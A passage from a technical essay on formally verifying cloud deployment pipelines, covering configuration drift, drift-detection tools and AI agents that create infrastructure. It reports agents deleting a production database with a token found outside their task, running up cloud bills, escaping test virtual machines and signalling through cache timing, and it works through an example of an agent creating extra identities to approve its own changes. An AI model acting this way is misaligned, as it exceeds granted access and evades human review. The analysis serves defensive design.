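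Teams can keep the code of such a step from changing by naming the full commit hash instead of a tag. Workflows that already named a pre-attack hash kept running the old code. In the model, naming the hash replaces an assumption about the maintainers' conduct with one about hash functions. The hash doesn't cover what the step downloads when it runs. If an action with a fixed hash fetches the newest release of some tool, that tool can still change without a commit in the team's repository.

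### Inferring a service's behaviour from observation

Where documentation is missing or unreliable, a team might try to derive a model of a service from its recorded traffic. *Mining Service Behavior for Stateful Service Emulation* (Hossain, Han and colleagues, 2025) does this with pairs of requests and responses. For each data record, such as a person in a staff directory, the method infers which kinds of response follow which earlier requests. After "add" has succeeded, for example, a second "add" for the same person returns "already exists". The resulting model can answer new requests in place of the service.

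They tested it on about 20,000 recorded interactions with a directory service and 20,000 with a bank service, each time withholding part of the recording and comparing the model's answers with the real ones. These results are for recordings that began with no existing data:

| Generated response | Directory service | Bank service |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the real one | 87.98% | 43.67% |
| Wrong outcome for the request | 2.92% | 26.05% |

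Most of the remaining responses had the right outcome and key fields but differed in details such as a telephone number or an account balance. Wrong outcomes are more serious, for instance when a withdrawal succeeds in the model but the real bank refused it. The method tracks the state of each account, such as open or closed, but whether a withdrawal succeeds also depends on the balance and the amount. Similarly, whether a cloud permission service allows a request can depend on group membership, inherited policies and the time of day. An inferred model that wrongly returns "denied" would hide the flow that the proof is meant to exclude.

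Recordings of a real service seldom start from an empty state, so a request to delete a record may succeed or fail because of events before the recording began. Hossain and colleagues assign a probability to each outcome. In a TLA+ model, this naturally becomes a nondeterministic choice between the two. That is safe for checking an invariant if the recording contains every possible outcome. For noninterference, it adds another unresolved choice, and the recording cannot show what determines the outcome.

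Language models can fill some of the gaps by reasoning. *MIRAGE* (Zhang, 2026) used a language model to simulate a service, generating a response to each request as it arrived. The evaluation used 110 scenarios from three small demonstration systems and focused on rare cases such as errors and boundary conditions. For example, one payment service declines any charge above $100, a limit that can't be inferred from recordings with no declined payments.

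The language model reproduced the values that mattered to the caller in 93 percent of scenarios when it could read the service's source code, and in 18 percent when it could not. Replaying the closest recorded response achieved 0 percent, and mining patterns from the recordings achieved 1 percent. These last two figures are so far below the directory result partly because Zhang tested unusual requests, while Hossain and colleagues tested requests of the same kinds as those recorded. The recordings for two of the three systems also contained no response bodies to copy.

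More capable models hardly helped. Zhang gave Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 the 90 scenarios that had failed without source code, and together they solved 11. Supplying an example response helped more with the form of the answers, raising the share with the right status codes and structure from 33 to 77 percent. The model mostly lacked information about the service that it could not get by reasoning, such as which accounts already existed in the database. Teams that use a hosted service normally don't have its source code either.

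Inferred models are more useful for finding errors in a contract than for replacing one. If the inferred model and the contract predict different responses to a request, an engineer can send that request to a test account and see which is right. But traffic recorded at the release step contains only that step's own requests. In the earlier example, the recording omits both the administrator granting the agent access through a different interface and the agent then writing to the store with its own account.

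## Configuration drift after verification

Configuration drift occurs when deployed resources diverge from the configuration a team declared or verified. Suppose a team adds `writers`, the set of accounts that may write to the production store, to its model and proves that only the release step can change production. The proof relies on the access rights the team declared at the time. An administrator can later change the real rights in the cloud provider's web console without changing the model or the files behind it.

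### Three records of the same infrastructure

Many teams describe their cloud setup in files instead of assembling it by hand, a practice called infrastructure as code. Engineers keep descriptions of servers, networks and access rights in a repository, review changes to them as they would for a program, and run a tool that creates the resources. The leading tool is Terraform, from the company HashiCorp. Yang, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents*, distinguish three records of the same infrastructure:

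- The **declared configuration** is the set of files that describe the resources the team wants.
- The **stored state** is a file in which Terraform lists the resources it manages, with their attributes as it last found them.
- The **actual resources** exist only at the cloud provider, which has no central record of them. To query a resource, one has to know that it exists.

`terraform plan` computes the actions that would make the actual resources match the files, and `terraform apply` carries them out. The table follows the list of accounts that may write to the store.

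| Event | Declared | Stored | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terraform sets up the store | release | release | release |
| Administrator gives the agent access in the console | release | release | release, agent |
| Terraform refreshes its stored state | release | release, agent | release, agent |
| Repair by overwriting the drift | release | release | release |
| Repair by updating the files instead | release, agent | release, agent | release, agent |

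After either repair, the three records agree and a drift scan finds nothing. But only overwriting restores the access rights that the proof assumed.

### How the records come apart

People cause much of the drift, usually for good reasons. In interviews at a major cloud provider, Yang and colleagues heard about three typical situations. During an incident, engineers apply a fix with whatever tool is fastest. When they tune performance, they try many settings and don't want to edit and deploy code for each one. When they debug a live system, they switch on extra logging or temporary dashboards. These changes become drift when nobody copies them into the code.

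Other changes happen automatically. A scaling service adds servers when traffic grows, and a managed database can install minor upgrades by itself.

Bugs in the tools are another cause. Terraform reaches each cloud through a plugin, whose read function copies the actual attributes into the stored state. HashiCorp's *Detecting Drift* tells plugin developers to record every attribute there, because Terraform can miss a change in any attribute that the function skips. If a plugin ignores an error while saving a list of values, Terraform treats the operation as successful even though the stored state is wrong. A fault can also occur at the cloud provider. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a server that starts without its intended firewall rules while Terraform reports success.

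*State Reconciliation Defects in Infrastructure as Code* (Hassan, Salvador and colleagues, 2024) examines 5,110 such bugs from the history of Ansible, another widely used tool. All of them concern the process by which Ansible compares the actual state with the desired one and corrects the difference. Some caused Ansible to infer the wrong state, and others caused it to apply access rules incorrectly.

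Large organisations also divide their infrastructure among several workflows, each with its own stored state. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* that a workflow cannot detect changes another is making at the same time, even when both depend on the same network or quota.

Independent measurements of how often drift occurs appear to be lacking. Research papers tend to cite Firefly, which sells tools for managing drift. Bhagvanthakur (2026), in *Demo*, cites its figure that two-thirds of organisations see measurable drift every week. *Interactive Clarification for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Synthesis* (2026) cites another Firefly survey, in which only 6 percent of practitioners said that code described all their infrastructure. Neither figure measures how much of the drift affected security.

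### A true theorem with a false premise

A noninterference theorem about a configured system guarantees that if the configuration matches the policy at the start, no forbidden influence occurs in any later run. The seL4 proof, for example, assumes that the initial distribution of access rights matches the policy. Drift makes such an assumption false. The theorem remains true and a proof checker still accepts it, but it no longer applies to the deployed system.

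Rerunning the proof doesn't reveal the problem if the model takes `writers` from the declared configuration. In the second row of the table, the files still list only the release step, so TLC would check the same model and report the same success. To learn whether the theorem still applies, somebody has to compare its premise with the actual resources.

### Which drift can open a flow

Configuration drift doesn't invalidate a proof if the theorem holds for every value the changed setting can take. For instance, automatic scaling can't invalidate a proof that covers any number of identical production servers. But if a proof assumes one particular value, any other value may allow a forbidden flow.

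| Drift | Can it open a forbidden flow? | Does a standard scan find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of identical servers | No, if the proof covers any number | Yes, unless the team excludes it |
| Text in a description field | No, if nothing reads it | Yes, if the files set it |
| Tag on a resource | Yes, if access rules refer to tags | Yes, if the files set it |
| Account added to a store's access list | Yes | Yes, if the files set the list |
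| Program code of a cloud function | Yes | Not with AWS's CloudFormation |
| New account with its own right to write to the store | Yes | No, because no record lists the account |

The name of a setting is a poor guide to how much a change to it matters, as tags show. Bhagvanthakur's tool tfdrift sorts drift into four levels of severity by resource type and attribute. It rates changes to access rules and network rules "critical", and changes to tags and descriptions "low" because other software changes them constantly. But some organisations grant access by tag. If anything tagged `team=release` may write to the store, adding that tag to the agent's build machine opens a flow from the machine to the store, and tfdrift's default rules would rate the change "low".

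To test tfdrift, Bhagvanthakur made 62 changes to a test environment on AWS. Eight concerned security and 34 were automatic scaling. Showing only alerts at the two highest severity levels cut the alerts from 62 to 17 and kept seven of the eight security changes, or 87.5 percent, although the paper reports 94 percent. The missed change altered the runtime of a cloud function (the software that executes its code), which tfdrift had ranked "medium". Since Bhagvanthakur chose the mix of changes, the reduction in alerts may be quite different elsewhere.

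The last row of the table is the most serious for a proof. On AWS, a new account can carry its own permission to write to the store without any change to the store's settings. The account appears in neither the declared configuration nor the stored state. HashiCorp's *Detecting and Managing Drift with Terraform* confirms that Terraform refreshes only the resources it manages. Terraform therefore misses both the new account and any software that somebody installs inside a managed server.

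### Detecting and repairing drift

A drift scan with Terraform has four steps:

1. Terraform reads the list of managed resources from its stored state.
2. For each one, the plugin asks the cloud provider for the current attributes.
3. Terraform updates its copy of the stored state with the answers.
4. It compares the result with the declared configuration and lists the differences.

HashiCorp's *Manage resource drift* works through an example. An engineer uses Terraform to create a server with a firewall group that allows remote login. The engineer then uses the command line to create a second group, which opens port 8080, and attach it in place of the first. A scan detects the change because Terraform tracks the server, but Terraform does not track the new group. If the engineer simply overwrote the drift, Terraform would reattach the old group but leave the new one in the account, where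 anyone could attach it again.

Scans miss some changes even to the resources on the list. Engineers can tell Terraform to ignore an attribute, such as a server's machine image, and it then reports "No changes" even if the server runs a different image from the one in the files. AWS's *Detect unmanaged configuration changes to stacks and resources with drift detection* lists further gaps in CloudFormation, AWS's own tool. CloudFormation compares only properties that the team set explicitly, so it misses changes to properties left at their defaults. It skips nested stacks, which are groups of resources inside other groups, unless someone scans them separately. It cannot compare the source code of functions on Lambda, AWS's service for running small programs. It reports a stack as "in sync" even if it can check none of the stack's resources.

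Drift detection also depends on when scans run. HashiCorp's hosted service can scan automatically, for instance every 24 hours. HashiCorp's *Health* explains that a new Terraform run cancels a scan in progress, so a busy workspace may go without scans. The service also pauses scanning after a failed run, even if that run was only a preview, until a later run succeeds. Many teams start a preview automatically for every proposed change, which allows anyone who can submit a change that fails to suspend their drift detection. Unreviewed content can thus influence the pipeline.

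Once a scan finds drift, the team can overwrite it or adopt it. Overwriting removes an unwanted grant, but it can also undo an emergency fix that keeps the service running. AWS's *Using drift-aware change sets* describes a preview that guards against this by comparing the actual resources, the last deployed configuration and the new one. Drift-aware change sets leave undeclared tags alone because access rules may depend on them, so they would not remove the harmful tag from the agent's build machine. For 27 resource types, they compare only the two configurations and ignore the actual state. These include the OpenID Connect identity provider, which many teams use to let an outside build service log in to their AWS account. If the repair fails partway, CloudFormation restores the resources to their state just before it, including the drift.

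Finding unmanaged resources takes a different kind of search, which Terraform has offered as a standard feature since version 1.14, according to HashiCorp's *Terraform search and import*. Engineers write the queries themselves, and HashiCorp's *Import existing resources in bulk* shows that each query has to name a resource type, so a query for servers will not find an unknown access role.

### NSync

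Consoles, command-line tools and Terraform all change cloud infrastructure through the same programming interface, and providers can log every call to it. Yang and colleagues built NSync, which reads this log and edits the Terraform files to match the changes.

In the first stage, the system discards calls that only read data and merges repeated attempts. A language model then labels each remaining call as creating, deleting, updating, attaching or detaching something. Fixed rules reduce the labelled calls to the changes that persist, so an attachment and a later detachment cancel out. In the second stage, a language model edits the files. It cannot test its edits on live infrastructure, so it uses a read-only report of the remaining drift and a tool that makes it review its own edits. It also keeps notes on each project for later repairs.

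Yang and colleagues evaluated NSync on five public Terraform projects with between 47 and 1,930 resources. Most of the scenarios, such as switching on monitoring for a server, came from AWS's published runbooks. A language model wrote each scenario as a modified configuration, which they deployed from a separate workspace so that the original workspace had no record of it. This produced 372 cases. The modified configuration also served as the reference answer. An attempt counted as correct if Terraform, after NSync's edit, had nothing left to do except import the new resources. The baseline was an agent with general editing tools and the same language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025.

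| | Correct at the first attempt | At least one of three attempts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline agent | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| NSync without notes from earlier repairs | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| NSync | 0.80 | 0.97 |

The headline result of 0.97 depends on knowing which of three attempts is right, and a team with real drift has no answer key to check them against. It could have expected a result closer to 0.80 from a single unsupervised run. Newer models would probably do better.

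Accuracy here means agreement with the actual resources, not with a security policy. NSync adopts every change it finds, and Yang and colleagues leave the question of which changes a team should revert to future work. If an administrator has given the agent write access, NSync working correctly will add the agent to the declared list. The baseline often failed because it wrongly concluded that applying the old files would solve the problem, but applying them would have been the right repair for the harmful grant. A team with a verified model should therefore send NSync's edits through the review gate and check the edited configuration against the policy before accepting it.

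The cancellation rule also hides temporary changes. If somebody attaches an access policy to the agent's account and detaches it ten minutes later, the rule removes both calls, even though the agent may have had enough time to change production. Removing them makes sense for a tool that describes the present state.

### RIVA and false data from tools

NSync relies on the log, and Terraform on its plugins, for accurate data. RIVA, built by Abuzakuk and colleagues, is meant for cases in which the detecting tool itself returns false data. In their example, a tool checks whether a server is reachable by looking up its address in a fixed table. If the network has since assigned that address to another machine, the tool reports success and the agent has no sign that anything is wrong.

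RIVA divides the work between two language-model agents. One, the verifier, picks a property from the specification, such as whether a server is reachable. The other devises a check, runs it and writes the result into a shared history. The verifier may draw a conclusion only after *K* different checks of the same property. This approach relies on two separate tools rarely failing in the same way. For example, one check might fetch a program's logs through the cluster's management tool, and another might read the log files directly on the machine.

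The evaluation used AIOpsLab, a benchmark from Microsoft Research in which agents detect, locate and explain faults in running services. To simulate false data, Abuzakuk and colleagues made either the log-reading tool or the metric-reading tool return an empty string. The baseline was ReAct, a common design in which a single agent alternates between reasoning and calling tools. The table gives the percentage of tasks each system solved.

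| System | All tools correct | Log tool broken | Metrics tool broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 28.0 | 25.9 | 28.6 |
| RIVA, *K* = 1 | 27.7 | 24.8 | 29.0 |
| RIVA, *K* = 2 | 43.8 | 46.7 | 53.3 |
| RIVA, *K* = 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When RIVA required two checks (*K* = 2), it solved 50.0 percent of tasks, averaged over the two broken tools, compared with 27.3 percent for the ReAct baseline. But the broken tools hardly affected ReAct, which solved 28.0 percent without them, and RIVA's score rose, so the experiment provides little evidence about resistance to false data. Abuzakuk and colleagues attribute most of the gain to dividing the work between two agents, yet RIVA with *K* = 1 has the same two agents and does no better than ReAct. The requirement for a second check seems to matter more. With *K* = 3, the benchmark offered too few different ways to check a property, so RIVA kept searching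 until it ran out of steps.

The tasks also involve diagnosing faults rather than comparing a declared configuration with the actual one, and an empty answer is easier to distrust than a plausible wrong one. Independent checks of access rights may be hard to find, because the console and the command line both query the provider's permission service, and a fault there would affect both. An attempted write from the agent's own account would be better evidence.

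### How long a harmful change lasts

Even a perfect scan leaves some time between a harmful change and its repair. Suppose harmful changes arrive at random at an average rate *r*, and a scan at intervals of *T* finds and repairs all of them at once. At time *t* after a scan, the system is out of policy if at least one change has arrived since, which has probability 1 − e^(−*rt*). The average of this over the whole interval is the share of time the system spends out of policy:

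*share* = 1 − (1 − e^(−*rT*)) / (*rT*)

With two harmful changes a week, daily scans give *rT* = 2/7 and a share of 13 percent, or about 22 hours a week. Hourly scans reduce the share to 0.6 percent, or one hour a week. When changes are rare compared with scans, the share is close to *rT*/2, because each change lasts half an interval on average. The rate of two a week is an illustration, as nobody seems to have measured the real one.

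The formula assumes immediate repair. If every repair finishes a time *D* after the scan that found the change, the second term is multiplied by e^(−*rD*).

| Interval between scans | Immediate repair | Repair after 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 57% | 61% |
| One day | 13% | 21% |
| One hour | 0.6% | 9.6% |

A team that already scans every hour thus gains much more from faster repairs than from more frequent scans.

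The assumption that scans find everything is more doubtful. Suppose the scan can't detect one harmful change in eight. At two harmful changes a week, an undetectable one arrives every four weeks on average and stays until someone finds it another way. After four weeks, the chance that at least one is in place is 63 percent, no matter how often the scan runs.

An attacker who knows the schedule can also change a setting just after a scan and restore it just before the next, so that neither scan detects the change. Checks that start whenever a configuration changes make this harder. AWS's *cloudformation-stack-drift-detection-check* describes a rule that runs both on such changes and periodically. These checks still run after the change, so only controls that block a change before it takes effect can reduce the exposure to zero.

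The effects of a short exposure may outlast it. TLA+ users normally prove an invariant such as `live \subseteq approved` by showing that it holds at the start and that every step preserves it. If the agent uses ten minutes of write access to install unapproved code, the invariant becomes false. Removing the agent from `writers` doesn't make it true again, so the proof cannot restart from the repaired configuration until somebody has also checked what is in production. CloudFormation will not help with that check if the agent replaced a Lambda function's code, because once the access rights are back to normal, it can report the stack as "in sync" while the function still runs the agent's code.

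## AI agents that create infrastructure the model does not contain

Drift changes the settings of resources already in the model. An AI agent with cloud credentials can also add resources. A coding agent testing a feature may create a database, a storage bucket, a cloud function and an identity for the function to run under, each with its own access rights. If the model contains only three identities, no variable describes the fourth, and no invariant restricts what it may do.

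### How quickly the configurations multiply

In a model with 3 identities and 2 stores, each identity either has or lacks write access to each store, so there are 3 × 2 = 6 possible access links and 2⁶ = 64 configurations. A checker can go through all 64 in an instant. Adding one identity and one store gives 4 × 3 = 12 links and 2¹² = 4,096 configurations. The team checked only the 64 in which none of the six new links exists, so the other 4,032 remain unchecked.

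| Identities | Stores | Possible links | Configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 64 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 4,096 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 1,048,576 |
| 6 | 5 | 30 | about 1.07 billion |

Most of these configurations will never occur. A real system starts from one of the original 64, and there are only 2⁶ = 64 ways to attach the new identity and the new store to it, but half of those ways give the new identity write access to the production store. The table also omits read access, which matters if the release step reads from a store the agent writes to. With separate links for reading and writing, the counts in the first two rows become 4,096 and 16.8 million.

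Access rights also multiply the number of states in the model. If rights can change at any time, the four-part pipeline model with two possible changes grows from 15 states to 15 × 64 = 960, and the two-copy check must cover up to 921,600 pairs. Adding one change, one identity and one store brings the model to 54 × 4,096 = 221,184 states and the check to up to 49 billion pairs.

### What a bounded check leaves open

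Neither Alloy nor TLA+ requires the number of parts to stay fixed. Alloy 6 lets a set of objects grow during a run, and a TLA+ specification can keep the identities in a variable:

```
Create == \E i \in Names \ ids, S \in SUBSET Stores :
            /\ ids' = ids \cup {i}
            /\ links' = links \cup ({i} \X S)
            /\ UNCHANGED <<proposed, approved, live>>
```

The step picks an unused name and a set of stores, then links the new identity to each of those stores. TLC and Alloy can search only up to a chosen number of identities, so a successful check rules out violations with that many identities or fewer.

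Suppose the review gate requires approvals from two identities other than the author's. There are two human reviewers, and the agent starts with one identity but can create others that also have the right to approve. The team wants to know whether everything that is live has approval from at least one human.

- With three identities, both humans have to approve the agent's changes.
- With four, the agent's second identity can supply one approval, but a human still has to supply the other.
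- With five, the agent proposes a change under one identity and approves it under the other two.

A check with up to four identities finds nothing wrong. If the gate required *k* approvals, the agent would need *k* + 1 identities to bypass it, so a stricter gate needs a larger check to expose the same flaw. The team could also miss the flaw by checking a different invariant, that every live change has two approvals from identities other than its author's. This invariant holds with any number of identities, but it doesn't show that a human approved the change unless different identities belong to different people.

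A better tool can't remove this limit in general. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in 1976 that no algorithm can decide whether a given right can ever leak in every access-control system whose commands can create users and files. Their proof uses the table of access rights to simulate a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, and each new user adds a cell to the machine's tape. If the commands can't create anything, the number of configurations is finite and an algorithm can search them all. A proof may still be possible for a particular pipeline if its rules for creating things are simple enough.

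### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies and kept its data with the hosting company Railway. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in PocketOS's staging environment, where engineers test changes before release. Its founder, Crane, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. The agent found an access token in a file unrelated to its task and, with a single request, deleted the volume, which held the production database.

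Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also delete volumes. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the token covered the entire Railway account. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted by operation, environment or resource, but Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one workspace or one project, down to a single environment. He concedes that these options were not obvious when creating a token. Neither type is limited to a particular operation, so if the domains belonged to production, a token restricted to production could presumably have deleted the volume as well.

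Railway's dashboard kept a deleted volume recoverable for 48 hours, but the API the agent used deleted it immediately. A model based on the dashboard would have separate steps for scheduling the deletion and carrying it out, with time to cancel in between. The agent's request skipped the intermediate state, so the real system had a run that this model does not allow. Railway has since added the same 48-hour recovery period to the API.

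Crane posted about 30 hours after the deletion, when PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup and Railway could not say whether it could recover the rest. Railway later recovered the database. Both accounts come from parties with a stake in who was blamed, but they agree on what the token could do and that the deletion was immediate.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A language model's explanation is weak evidence of what caused its earlier action. Still, a human modeller could easily make the same assumption and represent staging and production as separate parts that share no resources or credentials.

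The agent created nothing in this case, but the token shows why growing infrastructure is a problem even if nobody grants new rights. A right over everything in an account also covers whatever is added later, so every token with that right can access each new volume. The provider can also extend what an existing right covers. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes a three-person agency that had tried a chatbot on Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running language models. The agency's access keys carried full rights to Bedrock, and since 2025 AWS had enabled all models by default. Attackers who stole the keys ran up a bill of $14,000 in a day.

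### Five machines and a repeated template

DN42 is a hobby network whose members practise the techniques used in the internet's backbone. On 9 May 2026, an AI agent asked the network's administrators for help joining so that it could index the network. The network engineer Lan Tian (2026) quotes the request in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*. The agent wrote that its instructions prevented it from writing code in repositories and that its AWS key would expire the following week.

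The key had full access to the operator's AWS account, according to InfoQ. The agent started five machines with 48 virtual processors each, along with load balancers and cloud functions. Members of the network estimated that a rented server costing $5 a month could have handled the same work. The agent then applied its CloudFormation template repeatedly, which duplicated every resource in it. The operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged $6,531.30. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894.

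Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, cautions that these details come from Lan Tian's account and the operator's messages. The original request to DN42 and the email about the bill aren't publicly accessible, so outsiders can't check them.

The failed assumption was that applying a configuration twice has the same effect as applying it once. Infrastructure-as-code tools encourage this assumption because they change only the resources that differ from the configuration files. It holds as long as the tool updates the same stack, but creating a second stack from the same template creates a second set of machines.

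A TLA+ model can omit the duplication completely. Suppose applying the template adds the names of its five machines to a set called `machines`. Applying it again changes nothing, because a set contains each element only once, so duplication is another step missing from the model. After *k* applications, the model still has five machines, but the cloud account has 5*k*. To avoid this, the modeller has to identify each machine by the ID the provider assigns it.

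The reported damage was financial. In a pipeline, an agent that can create machines without limit could also break noninterference. Suppose the agent and the release step share a cloud account with a quota of 256 virtual processors. If the agent creates five 48-processor machines, only 16 processors remain, so a release that needs 32 fails, and the agent has influenced production without having any access to it.

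### Model error and excess permission

Both incidents involved a false belief about the system and a credential that allowed too much. They show ordinary assumptions failing, but they don't refute a proof, because neither operator is known to have had a formal model.

| | PocketOS | AWS bill |
|---|---|---|
| False assumption | A token made for domains can only change domains, and every deletion can be undone | Applying a template again creates nothing new |
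| Excess permission | Token for the whole Railway account | Unlimited right to create resources |
| What a correct model would have shown | A link from the token to the production volume | A creation step with no upper limit |

The two kinds of fault need different repairs. Correcting the model reveals the danger, but the danger remains until somebody changes the permission. Narrowing the permission protects a team even if it has no model. However, a team that narrows one token's permissions without correcting its model will probably issue the next token on the same false assumption.

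### Cutting the connection to the live internet

AI companies have run into a similar mismatch in their own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where its model Claude took unintended actions on real websites, with what Anthropic considers minimal real-world impact. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* recounts OpenAI's disclosure that agents it was testing got into an outside company's systems. A test environment is supposed to contain everything the agent can affect, but a live internet connection adds every website the agent can reach, and nobody has listed those websites.

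Both companies cut off live internet access. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic did so for all its internal evaluations. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes containing models in closed environments during research, and OpenAI now trains its most capable models without live internet access. For tasks that need the web, it built a large collection of stored pages. Both companies restricted the environment to fit the pipeline model rather than extending the pipeline model to cover the live web. A stored collection has a known number of pages, and forms submitted in it reach nobody.

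Isolating agents in virtual machines works only if they can't escape. Engadget reports that agents OpenAI had told to test the safeguards did escape. They also passed messages to one another through a processor's cache by timing how long data took to load, a kind of channel that the proofs about seL4 and SeKVM don't cover. OpenAI fixed the flaws it found in the virtual machines and added monitoring for agents that try to work together. A deployment pipeline can isolate only its test jobs this way, because its other jobs have to change a live system.

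### Proofs for any number of components

A team that can't shrink the world can look for a result that doesn't depend on how many parts there are. For rules about single links, an invariant will do. Let the rule be that only the release step may write to production:

```
OnlyRelease == \A l \in links : l[2] = "prod" => l[1] = "release"
```

The usual step-by-step proof of an invariant works for systems of any size. Here it fails at `Create`, because the set `S` of stores may include `"prod"`. With the extra condition `"prod" \notin S`, it succeeds for any number of identities, provided that no other step adds a forbidden link. The team must still limit the agent, but the proof shows exactly which limit this rule needs.

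Noninterference also concerns chains of flows, and types help with these. Suppose every resource has one of the four types in the pipeline policy (agent, reviewer, release step, production store), and information flows between resources of different types only if the policy allows it between their types. Then every chain of flows from one of the agent's resources to a production store passes through a resource of type reviewer, however many resources exist. This is because replacing each resource in the chain by its type, and leaving out steps within a type, gives a chain that the policy allows, and every such chain from agent to store passes through the reviewer.

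Van der Meyden's theorem about splitting the parts of an architecture turns this into a statement about noninterference for deterministic machines. The theorem assumes a fixed set of parts, which a modeller can provide by treating all future resources as present from the start but idle until they are created.

There are three places where this argument can fail in practice:

- **Trusted types.** If the agent can create a resource of type reviewer, every chain still passes through a reviewer, but the agent may control it. This is what happened with the five identities above.
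- **Shared names and quotas.** If the agent takes a bucket name that the release step needs, the release fails. The policy forbids this flow, but it does not appear as an access right.
- **Flows within a type.** The argument lets all resources of one type influence one another. That may be acceptable for the agent's test servers, but not for stores that hold different customers' secrets.

### A ceiling on what an agent can create or grant

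Another remedy leaves the agent free to create things but limits the rights of everything it creates. Call the agent, its creations, their creations and so on its family, and let *B* be a fixed set of rights over resources outside the family. Three conditions keep the family's outside rights within *B*:

1. The agent starts with no outside rights except those in *B*.
2. A member of the family can pass on only outside rights that it already holds.
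3. Nobody outside the family gives a member an outside right that is not in *B*.

The proof is by induction on grants. If every member is within *B*, the next grant keeps them there, because the right comes either from a member that already holds it or from an outsider that grants only rights within *B*. This is the same kind of result as authority confinement in seL4. The team can then represent the whole family as the single part "agent" in the four-part model, which keeps the check small.

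The ceiling limits only what the family can do to resources outside it. Noninterference also requires that the release step and the production store not read from the family's resources. Suppose the release step installs images from any bucket whose name begins with `build-`. The agent can create such a bucket without gaining any rights outside its family, so the team has to restrict the release step instead.

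The PocketOS case shows that condition 3 can fail even when nobody grants the agent more rights, because whoever can read a file containing a token can use that token's rights. Limiting the agent's own credentials is therefore not enough, and *B* has to include the rights of every credential the agent can reach. Abdelwahab recommends connecting agents through a newer Railway service that uses short-lived tokens, keeps none on the user's disk and offers a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab's claim that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong, because an agent that finds an old token elsewhere can still call the API directly.

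For AWS, InfoQ advises running each agent in a separate cloud account under a policy that denies large machine types. The policy applies to everything in that account, including whatever the agent creates. Tobias Schmidt, a consultant quoted by InfoQ, argues that restricting an agent to small machines limits the damage it can do. An agent would need about 39,000 servers at $5 a month to run up $6,531 in one day, so the restriction would help a great deal in practice. Proving an upper bound on spending also requires a limit on the number of machines. A separate account has its own quota, which sets that limit and keeps the agent from using up the release step's quota.

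A spending budget can't serve as the ceiling. AWS checks budgets against billing data that can lag actual use by up to 24 hours, so a $100 budget doesn't limit what an agent can spend in the first day.

### Creation only within declared types

The strictest remedy is to forbid the agent from creating any resource whose type is not in the model. The team might declare types for a preview server, a test database and a bucket that only test jobs can read. The agent can then create as many of these resources as its quota allows, but creating anything else requires a reviewed change to the list of types.

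A team can enforce this by moving creation rights from the agent to a small service. The agent requests a preview server, and the service creates one with the access rights the team has specified. The argument about types then applies if the service works correctly and nothing else can create resources.

A type's declaration has to cover the identity a server runs under, the network addresses it may contact, and who may read from it. If those are fixed, nothing running on the server can open a path to production that is missing from the model. Declaring the type by its contents would not work, because an agent can install a database or a build system on a preview server and the provider would still list one server.

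Neither incident fits a single remedy.

| Remedy | PocketOS | AWS bill |
|---|---|---|
| Proof for any number of components | Fails and so reveals the danger, if the model includes the token's real rights | No help unless the property mentions cost |
| Ceiling on rights and creation | Prevents the deletion if it covers tokens the agent can find | Prevents most of the cost if it limits size and number |
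| Declared types only | No help, since the agent created nothing | Prevents the large machines, but not many copies of small ones |

### Whether the limits cost too much

InfoQ, citing Lan Tian's chat logs, reports that after the bill the DN42 operator concluded that "next time a better agent is needed". Limits would only slow down an agent with good enough judgement, but PocketOS is evidence against relying on that judgement. Crane was using what was then Anthropic's flagship model, with written rules against destructive actions. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, but nobody can prove what a language model will do, so a noninterference proof has to cover everything the agent's credentials permit, including rights it never uses.

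A more serious objection is that limits stop useful work. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that separating AI data centres from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He questioned whether the safety gain justified the burden for one company acting alone. An OpenAI security engineer had also explained that training needs access to many different resources and that thousands of researchers build and change the training environments.

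OpenAI later replaced the agents' live internet access with stored pages, a much smaller step than cutting off a data centre. The company considers live access unnecessary for training and for most evaluation, though this is a judgement rather than a measurement of what the models lose. Anthropic had begun restricting its newest models two weeks before OpenAI's announcement.

How much a limit disrupts pipelines depends on its form. Crane wants destructive requests to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete, such as a text message to the owner. But Abdelwahab notes that build and deployment scripts rely on Railway to carry out an authenticated request without further confirmation, and this requirement would stop them too. The 48-hour delay lets the scripts run and leaves time to undo a mistake. It is less useful against unreviewed code, because restoring the old version doesn't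 reverse what the code did while it was live.

With declared types, the agent can create another preview server without approval, and only a new kind of resource has to wait for a reviewer. This rarely delays a team that releases the same few services every week, but it would often delay researchers who invent new environments every day. Researchers could instead give the agent a cloud account that has no rights over production and that no production system reads from. The agent can create anything there, and its results enter the pipeline as proposals for a human to review.

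## Checking the deployed system instead of the model

A pipeline model can go out of date whenever somebody changes an access right or creates a resource. A team can avoid part of this problem by analysing the live configuration and refusing any change that would break a rule. Access policies are the easiest part of the configuration to analyse, because the cloud provider stores them in a precise language and uses them to decide whether to allow every request.

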